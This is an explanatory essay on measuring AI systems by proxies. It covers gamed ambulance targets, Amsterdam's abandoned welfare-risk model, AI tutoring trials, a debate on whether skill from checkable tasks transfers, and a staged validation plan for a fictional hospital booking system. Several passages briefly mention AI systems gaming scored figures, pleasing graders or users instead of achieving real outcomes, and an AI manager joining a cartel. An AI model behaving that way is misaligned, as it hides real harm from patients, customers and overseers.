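In the early 2000s, the English government required ambulance services to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe how services met this target. Services classed anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of calls as life-threatening, a range that differences in patients' health could hardly explain. They also started the clock at different moments, and about a third "corrected" their records so that some responses of just over eight minutes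 appeared to take just under eight.

Recording a nine-minute ambulance response as eight minutes did not improve the patient's care. But other responses did get faster, and services that had performed badly for years improved once managers' jobs depended on it. Bevan and Hood complained that nobody could tell how much of the reported improvement was real, because the government relied on the services' own figures and rarely audited them. A health service that scored an AI dispatcher on the same figures would give it the same opportunities to distort them, including control over which calls count.

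### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried hard to avoid such mistakes when it built Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. In 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published a joint account of the project. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the applications with errors or fraud, and treat groups more equally than its caseworkers did.

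The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age. Its developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, paid outside consultants to review it and tested it for bias. An early version wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. The developers gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, which largely removed the difference on the test data.

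In 2023 the city ran a pilot on real applications for about three months, while caseworkers continued to make their own selections. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than the city had hoped and was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Amsterdam ended the project that November.

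The tests on old data had an important weakness. The model learned from past investigations, so it had findings only for people who had already been chosen for investigation, and those findings reflected what investigators looked for. Like health costs used as a measure of need, they recorded what an institution had done and only partly what was true about the people. New applicants were also a different group from the people investigated in the past. Finally, a pilot this small contains few wrongly flagged people from any one group, so chance may have contributed to the change in bias.

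The pilot served its purpose, although people who think cities should stay out of this field can point out that careful developers with a good budget still failed. The pilot compared the model with the caseworkers it was meant to improve on, using current applications, and the city accepted the result after spending several hundred thousand euros. If Amsterdam had relied on the test data alone, it would probably have introduced the model and announced that it was fair.

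A council that represents benefit recipients opposed the project from the start because its members objected to the city treating applicants as suspects. More accurate selection in the pilot would not have answered that objection, which concerns the frame. The city could have used a similar model to look for people who were entitled to more money than they had claimed.

### Better practice, worse exams

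In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four mathematics sessions, a teacher went over a topic, pupils practised it, and then they took an exam without books or AI. During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbooks, some could also use a GPT-4 chatbot, and some had a tutor built on the same model.

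| Help during practice | Practice score compared with notes only | Exam score compared with notes only |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Pupils with the chatbot often just asked for the answer, so they practised less than their scores suggested. They didn't think they had learned less. A school that judged the chatbot by finished exercises or by asking the pupils would have adopted it.

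The tutor gave hints and had instructions not to reveal the answer. Its prompt also contained the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes, which mattered because the ordinary chatbot solved the problems correctly only about half the time. The trial can't show how much each change helped. The tutor prevented most of the harm, but it more than doubled practice scores without any clear gain in the exam. Practice scores were therefore a poor proxy for learning with either kind of help.

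Other AI tutors have done better. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that Harvard physics students learned more in less time with a carefully designed AI tutor than in a class with group exercises. Those students were older and presumably more motivated, and the researchers tested them soon after the lesson. Neither trial shows what the students could still do a year later.

### Leaving and failing

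Companies and public institutions have to wait for the outcomes they care about, and they often lack a comparison group. A company that gives AI to all its staff in the same month can't tell whether higher sales came from the AI or from a good year. A ministry that changes every school at once has the same problem. Either could introduce the system in some branches or schools before others, but managers and ministers who believe in a system seldom want to delay it for some of the people they are responsible for.

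A company that optimises the wrong thing can lose its customers and close. This check on a bad proxy is slow and expensive, but it doesn't depend on anyone inside the company admitting the mistake. It works only if customers notice the harm and can buy elsewhere. People harmed by a firm's pollution, or by a cartel that its AI manager joined, can't stop buying from the firm if they never bought anything.

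In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an organisation that has got worse and complaining to it. A welfare applicant in Amsterdam can't apply to another city without moving there, and most parents can't easily move their children to another school mid-year. Public bodies therefore depend on complaints, courts, journalists and elections to find out that something is wrong. These channels are also slow, and they favour people with the time and confidence to use them, which many welfare applicants lack.

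A failing public system may look successful. If a delivery firm accuses honest customers of faking refund claims, some will stop ordering and its sales will fall. But when a city wrongly investigates welfare applicants, some people in need will give up their claims, reducing both welfare spending and the number of open cases. A city that scored its model on either figure would count this as an improvement.

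## Whether skill gained on checkable tasks carries over

A city that waits months to learn whether its welfare model works can't give an AI system much practice at assessing welfare applications. If skill gained on proofs and programs carried over to work like this, hospitals and ministries would need their own frames, simulators and evaluators much less.

### Reed's argument

Tom Reed's essay *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) disputes a common forecast. In that forecast, AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds a better one. Soon a data centre with little contact with the rest of the economy contains a superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly everything. Reed's argument against it runs roughly as follows:

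1. Nobody gets good at most tasks without practice.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most tasks.
3. Learning more from each example wouldn't help, because for most tasks there are no examples.
4. Simulation can't supply the practice, because a system can't judge success at a task it doesn't yet understand, and because people's preferences emerge only when they choose in a real market.
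5. Broad ability therefore has to wait until people use AI throughout the economy and the results come back.

Reed says that an isolated system that trained itself against benchmarks would only get better at benchmarks, though it would seem to be approaching superintelligence. He doesn't think superintelligence is impossible, and he doubts the world will look normal in 50 years.

### Practice and records

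Reed cites the unevenness of AI's abilities as evidence that skill needs practice. Models that outscored law graduates on the bar exam could still lose at noughts and crosses. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed thinks companies wouldn't bother if practice in one area improved everything else.

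Language is a partial counterexample. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in an interview published by McDowell (2026) that he was surprised models could learn language from the internet without acting in the world. He suspects they get some contact with reality through the people who rate their answers. Reed would reply that describing a task is different from doing it. Claude writes fluent advice about the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it, and Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

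"Practice" can also be defined broadly or narrowly. GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3 games it had never seen, perhaps because it had practised similar puzzles. If practice at one game counts as practice at another, Reed's premise still holds, but it no longer implies that every task needs its own data. The argument depends on how similar two tasks must be for practice at one to improve performance on the other, which experiments can measure.

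His claim about missing data is strongest for systems that learn by imitation. Programmers have posted millions of programs online, whereas people who negotiate or raise money have mostly posted advice. But a system with a good checker can produce its own examples. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by trial and error against a proof checker (Silver and Sutton, 2025, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*).

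Reed is right that a system can't learn from data that don't exist, however efficient it is. But efficiency affects how long we have to wait for real-world data. If a shop can try one pricing plan a day, a system that needs 10,000 attempts will take 27 years to learn, while one that needs ten will take ten days.

Reed answers that researchers in an isolated data centre couldn't tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems. They could partly tell by keeping one checkable field out of training, then counting how many attempts each method needs to learn it. This would work for chemistry puzzles or an unfamiliar programming language, but a method that learns those quickly might still learn shopkeeping slowly.

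Reed argues that a laboratory can't judge its own progress. As evidence, he cites METR's finding that maintainers would reject many code changes that pass automatic tests. Evaluators such as FrontierCode are stricter than such tests, but this partly supports his argument, because their standards come from maintainers of real projects.

### Hayek and the market

Reed calls his point about markets Hayekian, though he credits Ludwig von Mises in a footnote with making it first. In 1920 Mises argued that a socialist planner couldn't tell whether a project used resources worth more than what it produced, because materials and machines would have no prices without a market for them.

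Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) shifted the argument to what people know. The facts a planner would need are scattered among millions of people. A shipping agent, for example, knows which vessel is about to sail half empty. Prices let people respond to facts they have never heard. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

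Those facts exist, so a planner with enough sensors might collect many of them. Reed makes a stronger claim, that the data don't exist until the market generates them. This is closer to Hayek's 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, which argues that competition is worthwhile only because nobody can predict its results. A customer who has never been offered evening delivery may have no price in mind for it, so even a perfect record of the customer's past might not contain one.

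The argument covers only work whose success depends on what people choose. Whether a drug shrinks a tumour, for example, doesn't depend on a market. Finding out does take an experiment, so Reed could still say that AI has to wait for real-world results, but a company can run experiments without selling anything.

Shopkeepers don't know what will sell either, yet some do much better than others because they guess well and correct their mistakes quickly. An AI system could do better than them without simulating the market perfectly. GPT-4's forecasts of survey experiments also showed that preferences are partly predictable. Hayek gives a good reason to expect a limit to what simulation can reveal about markets, but he doesn't estimate where that limit is.

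### What Reed's opponents deny

Wei says a task is easy to train on when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks quality, and the score ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them. He expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years, and therefore denies that missing records are an obstacle where a checker exists. But he accepts that skill follows practice, so he expects AI to remain much better at checkable tasks than at others.

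David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, score and adjustment), argue that data won't stay scarce. They want AI systems to learn from measured consequences instead of experts' opinions, because experts won't reward a strategy whose merits they can't see. A fitness assistant could learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and step count, and a Spanish tutor from exam results. The system would adjust how much each measure counts based on how satisfied the user is.

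Silver and Sutton agree with Reed about much of the rest. They write that agents trained in simulators "did not leap the gap" to open-ended reality, and their proposal requires systems to act in the world. Such systems can also optimise the wrong proxy. For example, a drug that slows the heart would improve one of the fitness measures without making anyone fitter. The user's feedback would catch some such mistakes, but people often can't tell whether advice is helping them, and a system may learn to please them instead.

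The AI researcher Shunyu Yao comes closest to denying that each skill needs its own practice. In *The Second Half*, he says that reinforcement learning "finally generalizes". A language model he trained on text-based games in 2019 needed millions of steps to improve at one game and couldn't play the next. He thinks this changed because models now start with broad knowledge from reading and can reason before they act. A player who can think "this place is dangerous, so I need a weapon" can use the same thought in a new game.

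Yao points out that one recipe now works for software engineering, competition mathematics, creative writing and operating a computer. This shows that the recipe works in many fields, but it doesn't show that a model trained in one field becomes good at another, because companies trained models for many of these tasks. Yao also shares Reed's doubts about tests. An agent under test usually works alone on unrelated tasks, whereas an engineer at a company talks to colleagues and gets better as she learns the company's code.

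Hassabis argues that simulation can supply practice, at least for problems about natural systems. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he looks for problems with a huge number of possible answers, a clear objective, and enough data or a good enough simulator to learn which answers are plausible. An average protein could fold into roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes, and AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 known structures to find a plausible shape in seconds. He suspects that neural networks can learn most natural systems, because what survives in nature tends to have a stable structure.

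He hopes eventually to simulate a whole cell, so that biologists can explore in the simulator and use the laboratory only to check their findings. This would greatly reduce the need for real-world feedback but not remove it. Such a simulator is still a hope, since the best entries in the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge started from laboratory measurements. His reason for optimism applies less well to markets, where people change their behaviour once a system starts to predict it.

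### Where else machines can grade

In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner reduced much of this dispute to two questions. She asked where, beyond mathematics and coding, a machine can grade answers to hard problems, and how far gains in those graded areas will carry over to other work.

She warned against confusing whether a task has a definite answer with whether its result is easy to check. Whether a series of reactions produces a given chemical has a definite answer, but finding out takes a laboratory. Writing a poem that meets certain constraints has no single right answer, but a program may be able to check the constraints immediately.

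Researchers have since extended automatic grading to many kinds of computer work. *CUA-Gym* (2026) generates mock websites on which models practise using a computer. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests of software tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of artificial training environments increased from 0 to 1,978, though the gains slowed after 500. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes 403 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and browsers. A program checks the final result of each task.

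A grading program can check whether a meeting is in everyone's calendar, but not whether it was worth holding. Toner guessed that developers would find ways to grade some new fields automatically, but that these would cover a small proportion of what people want AI to do. That guess still seems about right for outcomes, though machines can now grade many of the steps towards them.

Reed assumes that building skills one at a time will be slow and expensive. *Automation's Asymptote*, from the investor newsletter MBI Deep Dives, pairs this assumption with a point from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that even very inefficient training can be worth the money, because a company trains a model once and then uses what the model learned in billions of sessions.

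The speed depends on how many repairs are needed. Suppose the economy consists of 20,000 kinds of task and each takes one engineer a week. A thousand engineers would finish in 20 weeks. If each kind of task turns out to have a hundred separate failures, and each failure takes a week to repair, they would need nearly 40 years, unless AI builds the environments too or one repair also fixes other failures. Toner's second question is how often one repair fixes others.

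### How far gains spill over

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on competition mathematics, with a point for each correct final answer, and another on open-ended conversation, with responses scored by a reward model that was never given a correct answer.

| Training | Mathematics test | Programming test | Conversation test |
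|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, automatic checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training only on mathematics greatly improved the model's programming and produced 45% of the gain in conversation that training directly on conversation did, which is clear evidence of spillover. But another model of the same size, trained on about 230,000 questions with checkable answers from many fields, scored only 30.3% on the conversation test. Far more training on checkable tasks, across a wider range of subjects, hardly added to the spillover.

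Almost any practice might also have produced some of the improvement, because the starting model had little training in answering requests. In mathematics, Yin and colleagues checked that the gains came mostly from better reasoning rather than tidier answers. Another language model judged the conversations, and it may favour the same kinds of response as the reward model.

In this experiment, conversation practice improved mathematics as much as mathematics practice did, but mathematics practice did not improve conversation as much as conversation practice did. Other studies found something similar. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found that models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on code but lost 0.3 on tasks that need specialised knowledge, whereas training on those tasks did help with mathematics and code. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that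 practice in any of four fields improved mathematics, while logic and puzzles mostly needed direct practice. Skill seems to transfer to mathematics more easily than from it, which is a problem for anyone hoping that mathematics training will improve other skills.

The text a model was trained on may explain part of this. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that practice in other fields helped most in mathematics, code and science, which are common in training text, and much less in logic, simulation and data tables. If practice mainly brings out what a model has already learned from that text, spillover will be weakest where Reed says records are missing.

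Several results point the other way:

- *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training raised one model's average on puzzles from 9% to 24%, though it made the model worse at coding.
- In *REASONING GYM* (2025), practice at games improved algebra by 21.8% and a group of cognition tasks by 13.1%.
- *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that models generalised well beyond mathematics if they had learned it by reinforcement, but not if they had learned to imitate worked solutions.

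*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that reinforcement damages other skills less than imitation does, but it found limited gains outside mathematics. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found negligible gains there, and its larger models got worse at logic puzzles. The studies used different models and tests, which probably explains some of the disagreement. All the models were much weaker than today's best.

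Results from agents that take many steps support Reed better. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models in one of five simulated settings, including an online shop, a household and a grid of rooms, and tested them in all five. Skill carried over well within a setting but mostly didn't carry over to other settings. Practice on the easier shopping tasks raised one model's score on the harder ones by 60 points. The same model gained an average of 41 points in the setting where it had trained and 3.4 points elsewhere, about 8% as much. Training on the grid cut its shopping score from 28.6% to 10.3%. Training in several settings gave better results overall.

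Later experiments with longer tasks are more encouraging. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a model trained on 1,700 coding tasks improved by 4.7 to 20 points on six outside coding benchmarks. On one, where each program takes hours to build, it went from 1 success in 20 to 5 in 20, too few to rule out chance. The researchers think it mainly learned "a way of finishing work". Training on the office tasks described earlier, which included no programming, also improved performance in software engineering, perhaps because both involve keeping track of a long job.

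A habit of finishing work properly would be useful on almost any task, but a habit of pleasing the grader could also carry over, and it might not show up in any of these benchmarks.

The way a task is done can matter more than its subject. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) reports that writing documentation inside a large project was better preparation for fixing bugs in such a project than writing short scripts was. The benefit of practice can also be narrow. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), practice with one object in up to 16 scenes raised a robot's success in new scenes by 31 to 36.5 points, depending on the training method. With new objects, the robot initially did worse than before practice under both methods, and its performance recovered under only one of them as the researchers added scenes.

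Nearly all these experiments test whether skill carries over from one automatically graded task to another. They don't test whether patients get better or a company keeps its customers, and trials in clinics and firms have found that models with high scores can do little to improve such outcomes.

The success of leading models doesn't settle the question either, because companies reveal little about how they train them. Toner gives the example of OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. She couldn't tell whether OpenAI had found a way to grade web research on a large scale, or whether skill from mathematics and code had carried over so well that the model needed only a little further training.

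### Three different claims

People on both sides often conflate three claims: that AI will improve at tasks nobody can check automatically, that it will do so without real-world feedback, and that it will do so quickly.

There is good evidence that AI will improve at such tasks, and Reed agrees. He expects the improvement to come from deployment, whereas Yin and colleagues' experiment suggests that some of it carries over from training on mathematics.

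The evidence that AI can do without real-world feedback is much weaker. Yin and colleagues' better conversational model learned from human preferences, which are a form of real-world feedback. Silver and Sutton want more measurement, and Hassabis keeps a laboratory to check results. Of the four opponents, only Yao gives a reason to think a model could do well in a field where it has had no feedback, and he still wants more realistic tests.

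Reed's argument doesn't settle how fast progress will be, because it concerns an isolated data centre, whereas AI companies sell their models and learn from how people use them. Even if all his premises are right, progress could be fast in customer service, where a firm finds out within days whether a complaint came back. Companies would still have to wait a year for the results of a year-long drug trial. Reed mentions that a laboratory might build its own factories to get the data, though he expects this to be slow and expensive.

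### What would change each side's mind

Reed would be wrong if developers trained a model without data or feedback from some field, froze it, and it then got better measured results in that field than experienced people. For example, it might run ten real shops more profitably than ten good managers from the first month. One such result might be luck, but Reed would find it very hard to explain the same result in several unrelated fields.

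Yao's view would look doubtful if companies greatly increased training on checkable tasks over several generations of models, and results in the fields left out of that training stayed flat until companies added data from those fields. A few years of flat results might not be enough evidence, however. A commenter on Reed's essay points to "grokking", in which a network's performance on unfamiliar examples suddenly jumps after long training.

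Wei's law is harder to test because it covers only problems that are "possible to solve". If AI fails at a problem, a defender can say the problem had no solution. A fairer test would use problems that people have already solved but whose solutions no model has seen. If one of these problems met all five of Wei's conditions and AI still could not solve it after years of serious effort, the law would be false.

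Silver and Sutton's proposal would fail if the assistants improved the numbers they learned from, but an independent check a year later found their users no better off than people without assistants. Hassabis's hope would become less plausible if cell simulators kept getting more data and still couldn't predict the effects of new kinds of treatment.

Toner's forecast lies between the two sides. She expected enough spillover that a model would need only hundreds or thousands of hand-picked examples to do excellent work in a new field, but she didn't know how broad each field would be. Reed's wait would be short if one set of examples taught a model to be a personal assistant, but it could be very long if booking flights and scheduling meetings each needed a separate set. Developers could find out by training a model on one set of office tasks and recording how many examples it needs for each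 new kind of task.

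## A validation plan, from first test to routine use

If a company offers a hospital a system that does well in a simulator, the hospital has to find out whether the system will help its own patients. It can't wait for researchers to settle how far skill carries over from one field to another.

Suppose a group of hospitals runs 260 weekly outpatient clinics. Clerks book the appointments, and doctors set a date by which each new patient should have a first visit. The group wants patients to get treatment before their condition worsens. A developer has built an AI system to make the clerks' booking decisions, and has optimised it in a simulator based on three years of the group's records. Its score is the share of appointment slots that patients use. In the simulator this rises from 82% to 93%, mainly because the system double-books a slot when it expects a patient not to turn up. (The group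 is fictional, and so are all its results below.)

This is a good reason to test the system, but not yet to use it. The group can test it in five stages, any of which may end the project.

| Stage | What the group learns | What would stop the process |
|---|---|---|
| Registered predictions | What success would look like, and whether the system beats a simple rule on old records | Nobody can state a prediction that might turn out false, or the simple rule does as well |
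| Silent trial | Whether the system works on live data | Its forecasts miss by more than an agreed margin, or it proposes a dangerous booking |
| Small randomised trial | Whether patients benefit, and whether there is a large harm | Patients don't benefit, or a large harm is still plausible |
| Staged extension | Whether there are smaller harms or differences between sites | Harm passes an agreed limit, or the benefit disappears at new sites |
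| Continued audits | Whether the benefit lasts | The score and the audit results move apart, and nobody can find and fix the cause |

### How much evidence a use needs

Not every use needs all five stages at full length. Engineers and drug regulators decide how much evidence to require for a model by considering both the model and the decision that depends on it.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set out an influential method for assessing the credibility of physics-based models of medical devices in *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), usually called V&V 40. As Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021) explain in *In silico trials*, a team first writes down the question it wants to answer and the model's *context of use*, meaning what the model will contribute to the answer and what other evidence will be available.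 The team then rates *model influence* (how much the decision depends on the model compared with the other evidence) and *decision consequence* (how much harm a wrong decision could do). Together these give the *model risk*.

The higher the risk, the more thoroughly the team has to check the code and compare the model's predictions with measurements. The team also has to judge *applicability*, or how closely the conditions of those comparisons resemble the intended use.

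The same model can therefore need different amounts of evidence for different uses. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* describes a model with two uses. A wrong decision would do medium harm in both, but the model had high influence on the decision in one and medium influence in the other, so the researchers set different pass marks for its predictions.

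In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adapted these ideas for AI models that support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) has seven steps. A company defines the question, defines the context of use, rates the risk, plans its tests, runs them, reports the results with any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is good enough for that use.

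In one of the FDA's examples, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and a model alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose. The model's influence and the consequence of an error are both high, so the risk is high. In another example, a model checks how full each vial of an injected drug is. Errors would again be serious, but staff also measure a sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

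If a model falls short, a company can rely on it less by adding other evidence, test it more rigorously, give it more data, add safeguards, or try another kind of model. It can also change or abandon the proposed use.

The FDA's guidance is still a draft, according to its *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, but a broader international guideline, M15, is final. The EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2026, and the FDA has issued the same guideline in the United States. M15 covers AI along with other kinds of model and uses nearly the same ratings as the FDA's draft.

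The booking system would be high-risk if it booked every patient without supervision, since a delay could kill someone with cancer. The group can reduce the system's influence by leaving urgent referrals to clerks and blocking any booking later than the date set by the doctor. Asking a clerk to approve every booking would probably help less, because someone who approves hundreds a day may rarely overrule the system. If the system only suggested whom to phone about a cancelled routine appointment, a silent trial and occasional audits might be enough.

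Neither rating accounts for how hard a system has searched for a high score. The applicability judgement is the best place to consider this. If clerks double-booked at most 5% of slots and the system double-books 20%, the simulator's past accuracy is weak evidence about the system's schedules. The FDA's draft also leaves out drug discovery, where companies search through the most candidates.

### Putting predictions on record

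Before anyone sees new results, the group writes down what it expects and gives a dated copy to someone outside the project. It predicts that:

- patients will use 93% of slots, up from 82%;
- 83% of new patients will have a first visit by their doctor's date, up from 78%;
- about 10% of new patients will have an emergency admission within 90 days of referral, as they do now;
- clinics will finish no more than 10 minutes late on average.

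The group also records how it will analyse the data, which results would end the project and who will make that decision. The EMA recommends that companies set their criteria and analysis plan before they open the data or run the analysis, and justify any later change. Without such a plan, a team that looks at 20 unrelated outcomes has a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant result even if the system affects none of them.

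The system also has to beat a simple rule on old records that its developers haven't seen. The rule might be to double-book anyone who missed two of their last three appointments. The group should use the same records to check whether past changes that filled more slots also got more patients seen on time.

### A silent trial

In a silent trial, the system makes decisions on live data, but nobody who treats or books patients sees those decisions. *The silent trial* (Kwong and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney has a blockage. On old data, the model had a 90% chance of ranking a blocked kidney above an unblocked one. In the silent trial this fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences,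 the figure was 85% to 91% in two further sets of patients.

*DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside a hospital's records system, reports that silent trials can also expose a fault in how developers choose training cases: they sometimes use facts that nobody knows until later. The hospital group finds this fault in its booking system. The developers had left out every appointment that a hospital later cancelled, so the system predicts that 90% of bookings will go ahead, when only 82% do. After they correct the error, the simulator's predicted use of slots falls from 93% to 91%. The group records the new prediction alongside the old one.

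During the same weeks, doctors compare the system's proposed appointment with the clerk's for 200 randomly chosen patients, without knowing which is which. They prefer the system's choice in 104 cases, or 52%. The margin of error for a pass rate *p* in *n* cases is about

1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*],

which here is 7 percentage points. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 45% to 59%, so the system might be somewhat worse than the clerks or somewhat better. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,400 cases. At ten minutes each, that is 400 hours of doctors' time instead of 33.

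None of the 200 bookings looks dangerous, but the true rate of dangerous bookings could be as high as 1.5%, or 1,500 a year if the group makes 100,000 appointments a year. A program should therefore check every booking against the doctors' dates, and the team should test unusual cases. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends such stress tests, along with checks for bias between groups of patients, before a system leaves the silent stage.

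Silent trials have no agreed length. At one children's hospital, a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay ran silently for six months and 1,052 admissions, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. A 2026 review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found that methods vary widely and that formal guidance is missing. The group has to choose its own length and pass mark, preferably before the trial starts.

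A silent trial is also less informative about a booking system than about a diagnostic model. The model's prediction doesn't change whether a kidney is blocked. But if nobody follows the booking system's schedule, the trial can't show whether patients would have accepted its appointments or how a double-booked clinic would have coped.

### How large a trial has to be

The group now needs to compare patients whose appointments the system books with patients whose appointments clerks book. The outcome closest to its purpose is emergency admission within 90 days, and it wants to know if the system raises this from 10% to 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

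7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. (The 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and power.)

| Change in the outcome | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% to 15% | 680 |
| 10% to 12% | 3,800 |
| 1% to 1.2% | 43,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.12% | 430,000 |

Every row except the first shows an increase of a fifth, but the number of people needed rises about tenfold each time the outcome becomes ten times rarer. Deaths are often so rare that a single hospital cannot enrol enough people for a trial.

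By contrast, a predicted rise in slot use from 82% to 91% would show up after about 40 clinic sessions in each group, if use varies by about 14 points from one session to the next. With 30 clinics in each group, that takes less than two weeks. Measuring the effect on emergency admissions means recruiting thousands of patients and then waiting another 90 days. A manager who has to report progress every quarter will be strongly tempted to report slot use and assume admissions will improve too.

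The trial also has to randomise clinics rather than individual patients, because a slot that the system gives to one patient is no longer available to another. Results tend to be slightly more alike within a clinic than between clinics, so each patient adds less information than an unrelated patient would. If each clinic contributes 60 patients and the correlation between their results is 0.01, the trial needs about 1.6 times as many people, or 6,100 in each group instead of 3,800. Adding clinics would help much more than running the trial for longer. In this example, 30 clinics in each group could never provide as much information as 3,800 unrelated patients, however long the trial ran, unless the analysis also used the clinics' earlier results.

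The group starts with 60 clinics for six months, which gives 1,800 patients in each half. This trial has about an 84% chance of detecting a rise in emergency admissions from 10% to 14%, but only a one-in-three chance of detecting a rise to 12%. It can rule out a large harm and measure more common outcomes. Clerks are allowed to overrule the system during the trial, as they could in routine use, because the FDA recommends testing the person and the model together whenever a person takes part in the decision.

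Slot use rises to 91%, as predicted, and the share of new patients seen by the date their doctor set rises from 78% to 83%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The emergency admission rate is 11% with the system and 10% with clerks. Allowing for chance, the true difference could range from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 3.5.

The trial found no significant harm, but admissions went up. Because such a result can be used to argue for or against the system, the group had decided in advance to extend the system only if more patients were seen on time and the trial made a 4-point rise in admissions unlikely. The system narrowly passes under this rule.

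### Extending it in stages

The other 200 clinics now join in two stages. A random draw decides which 100 get the system first, and the rest keep their clerks for six more months. This gives the group 6,000 patients on each side, nearly enough to detect the 2-point rise that the small trial could easily have missed. The group can also check whether the benefit holds in clinics unlike the first 60, such as one where many patients need an interpreter.

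It should also collect evidence about the staff. Schwartz and Waters (2026) argue in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that an organisation can't learn from benchmark scores whether a tool saves its staff time or creates work elsewhere, because people adapt, ignore and work around their tools. For example, a measure of slot use wouldn't include the time a clerk spends apologising to double-booked patients.

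The group has to decide beforehand how often it will look at the results. If it checks admissions five times and stops at the first significant difference, it has about a 14% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%. Statisticians deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at each early look. But if the system clearly caused a serious injury, even just one, the group should respond without waiting for statistics.

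### Scheduled and triggered audits

The developers retrain the system every month. Three months into the extension, slot use has risen from 91% to 95%, but the share of patients seen on time is still 83%. A rising proxy with a flat audit measure is the clearest sign that a group needs an extra audit.

Another sign is that the schedules have begun to look alike. Routine check-ups that the system has brought forward now take up 70% of newly filled slots, up from 30% at the start. Clinics are also finishing 35 minutes late, while the simulator still predicts 10 minutes.

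Alarms like these need sensible thresholds. If the group checks three signs every week and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will investigate about eight false alarms a year, and people may stop taking the alarms seriously. The group could wait to investigate until a sign has lasted three weeks, but a real fault would then also last three weeks longer.

The group also needs scheduled audits, because some faults don't trigger an alarm. Every three months, doctors review 200 randomly chosen bookings and a separate batch of unusual-looking ones. The unusual bookings are more likely to reveal new problems, but the group estimates the error rate from the random ones alone, because including the unusual ones would skew it.

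Audits are a limited substitute for a trial. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before these devices go on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. That monitoring might include repeated benchmark tests and doctors' reviews of a sample of real cases.

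That could be a reasonable exchange for a low-risk device, and monitoring should catch a large decline. But if two audits of 200 cases each have pass rates near 50%, the rates have to differ by about 10 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Doctors reading 200 bookings would also be very unlikely to notice that emergency admissions had risen from 10% to 12%. To detect a rise that small, the group could permanently keep a few randomly chosen clinics on clerks' bookings. This would also keep some clerks in practice in case the system failed, but the arrangement becomes harder to justify to patients as the evidence for the system improves.

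### Finding the fault

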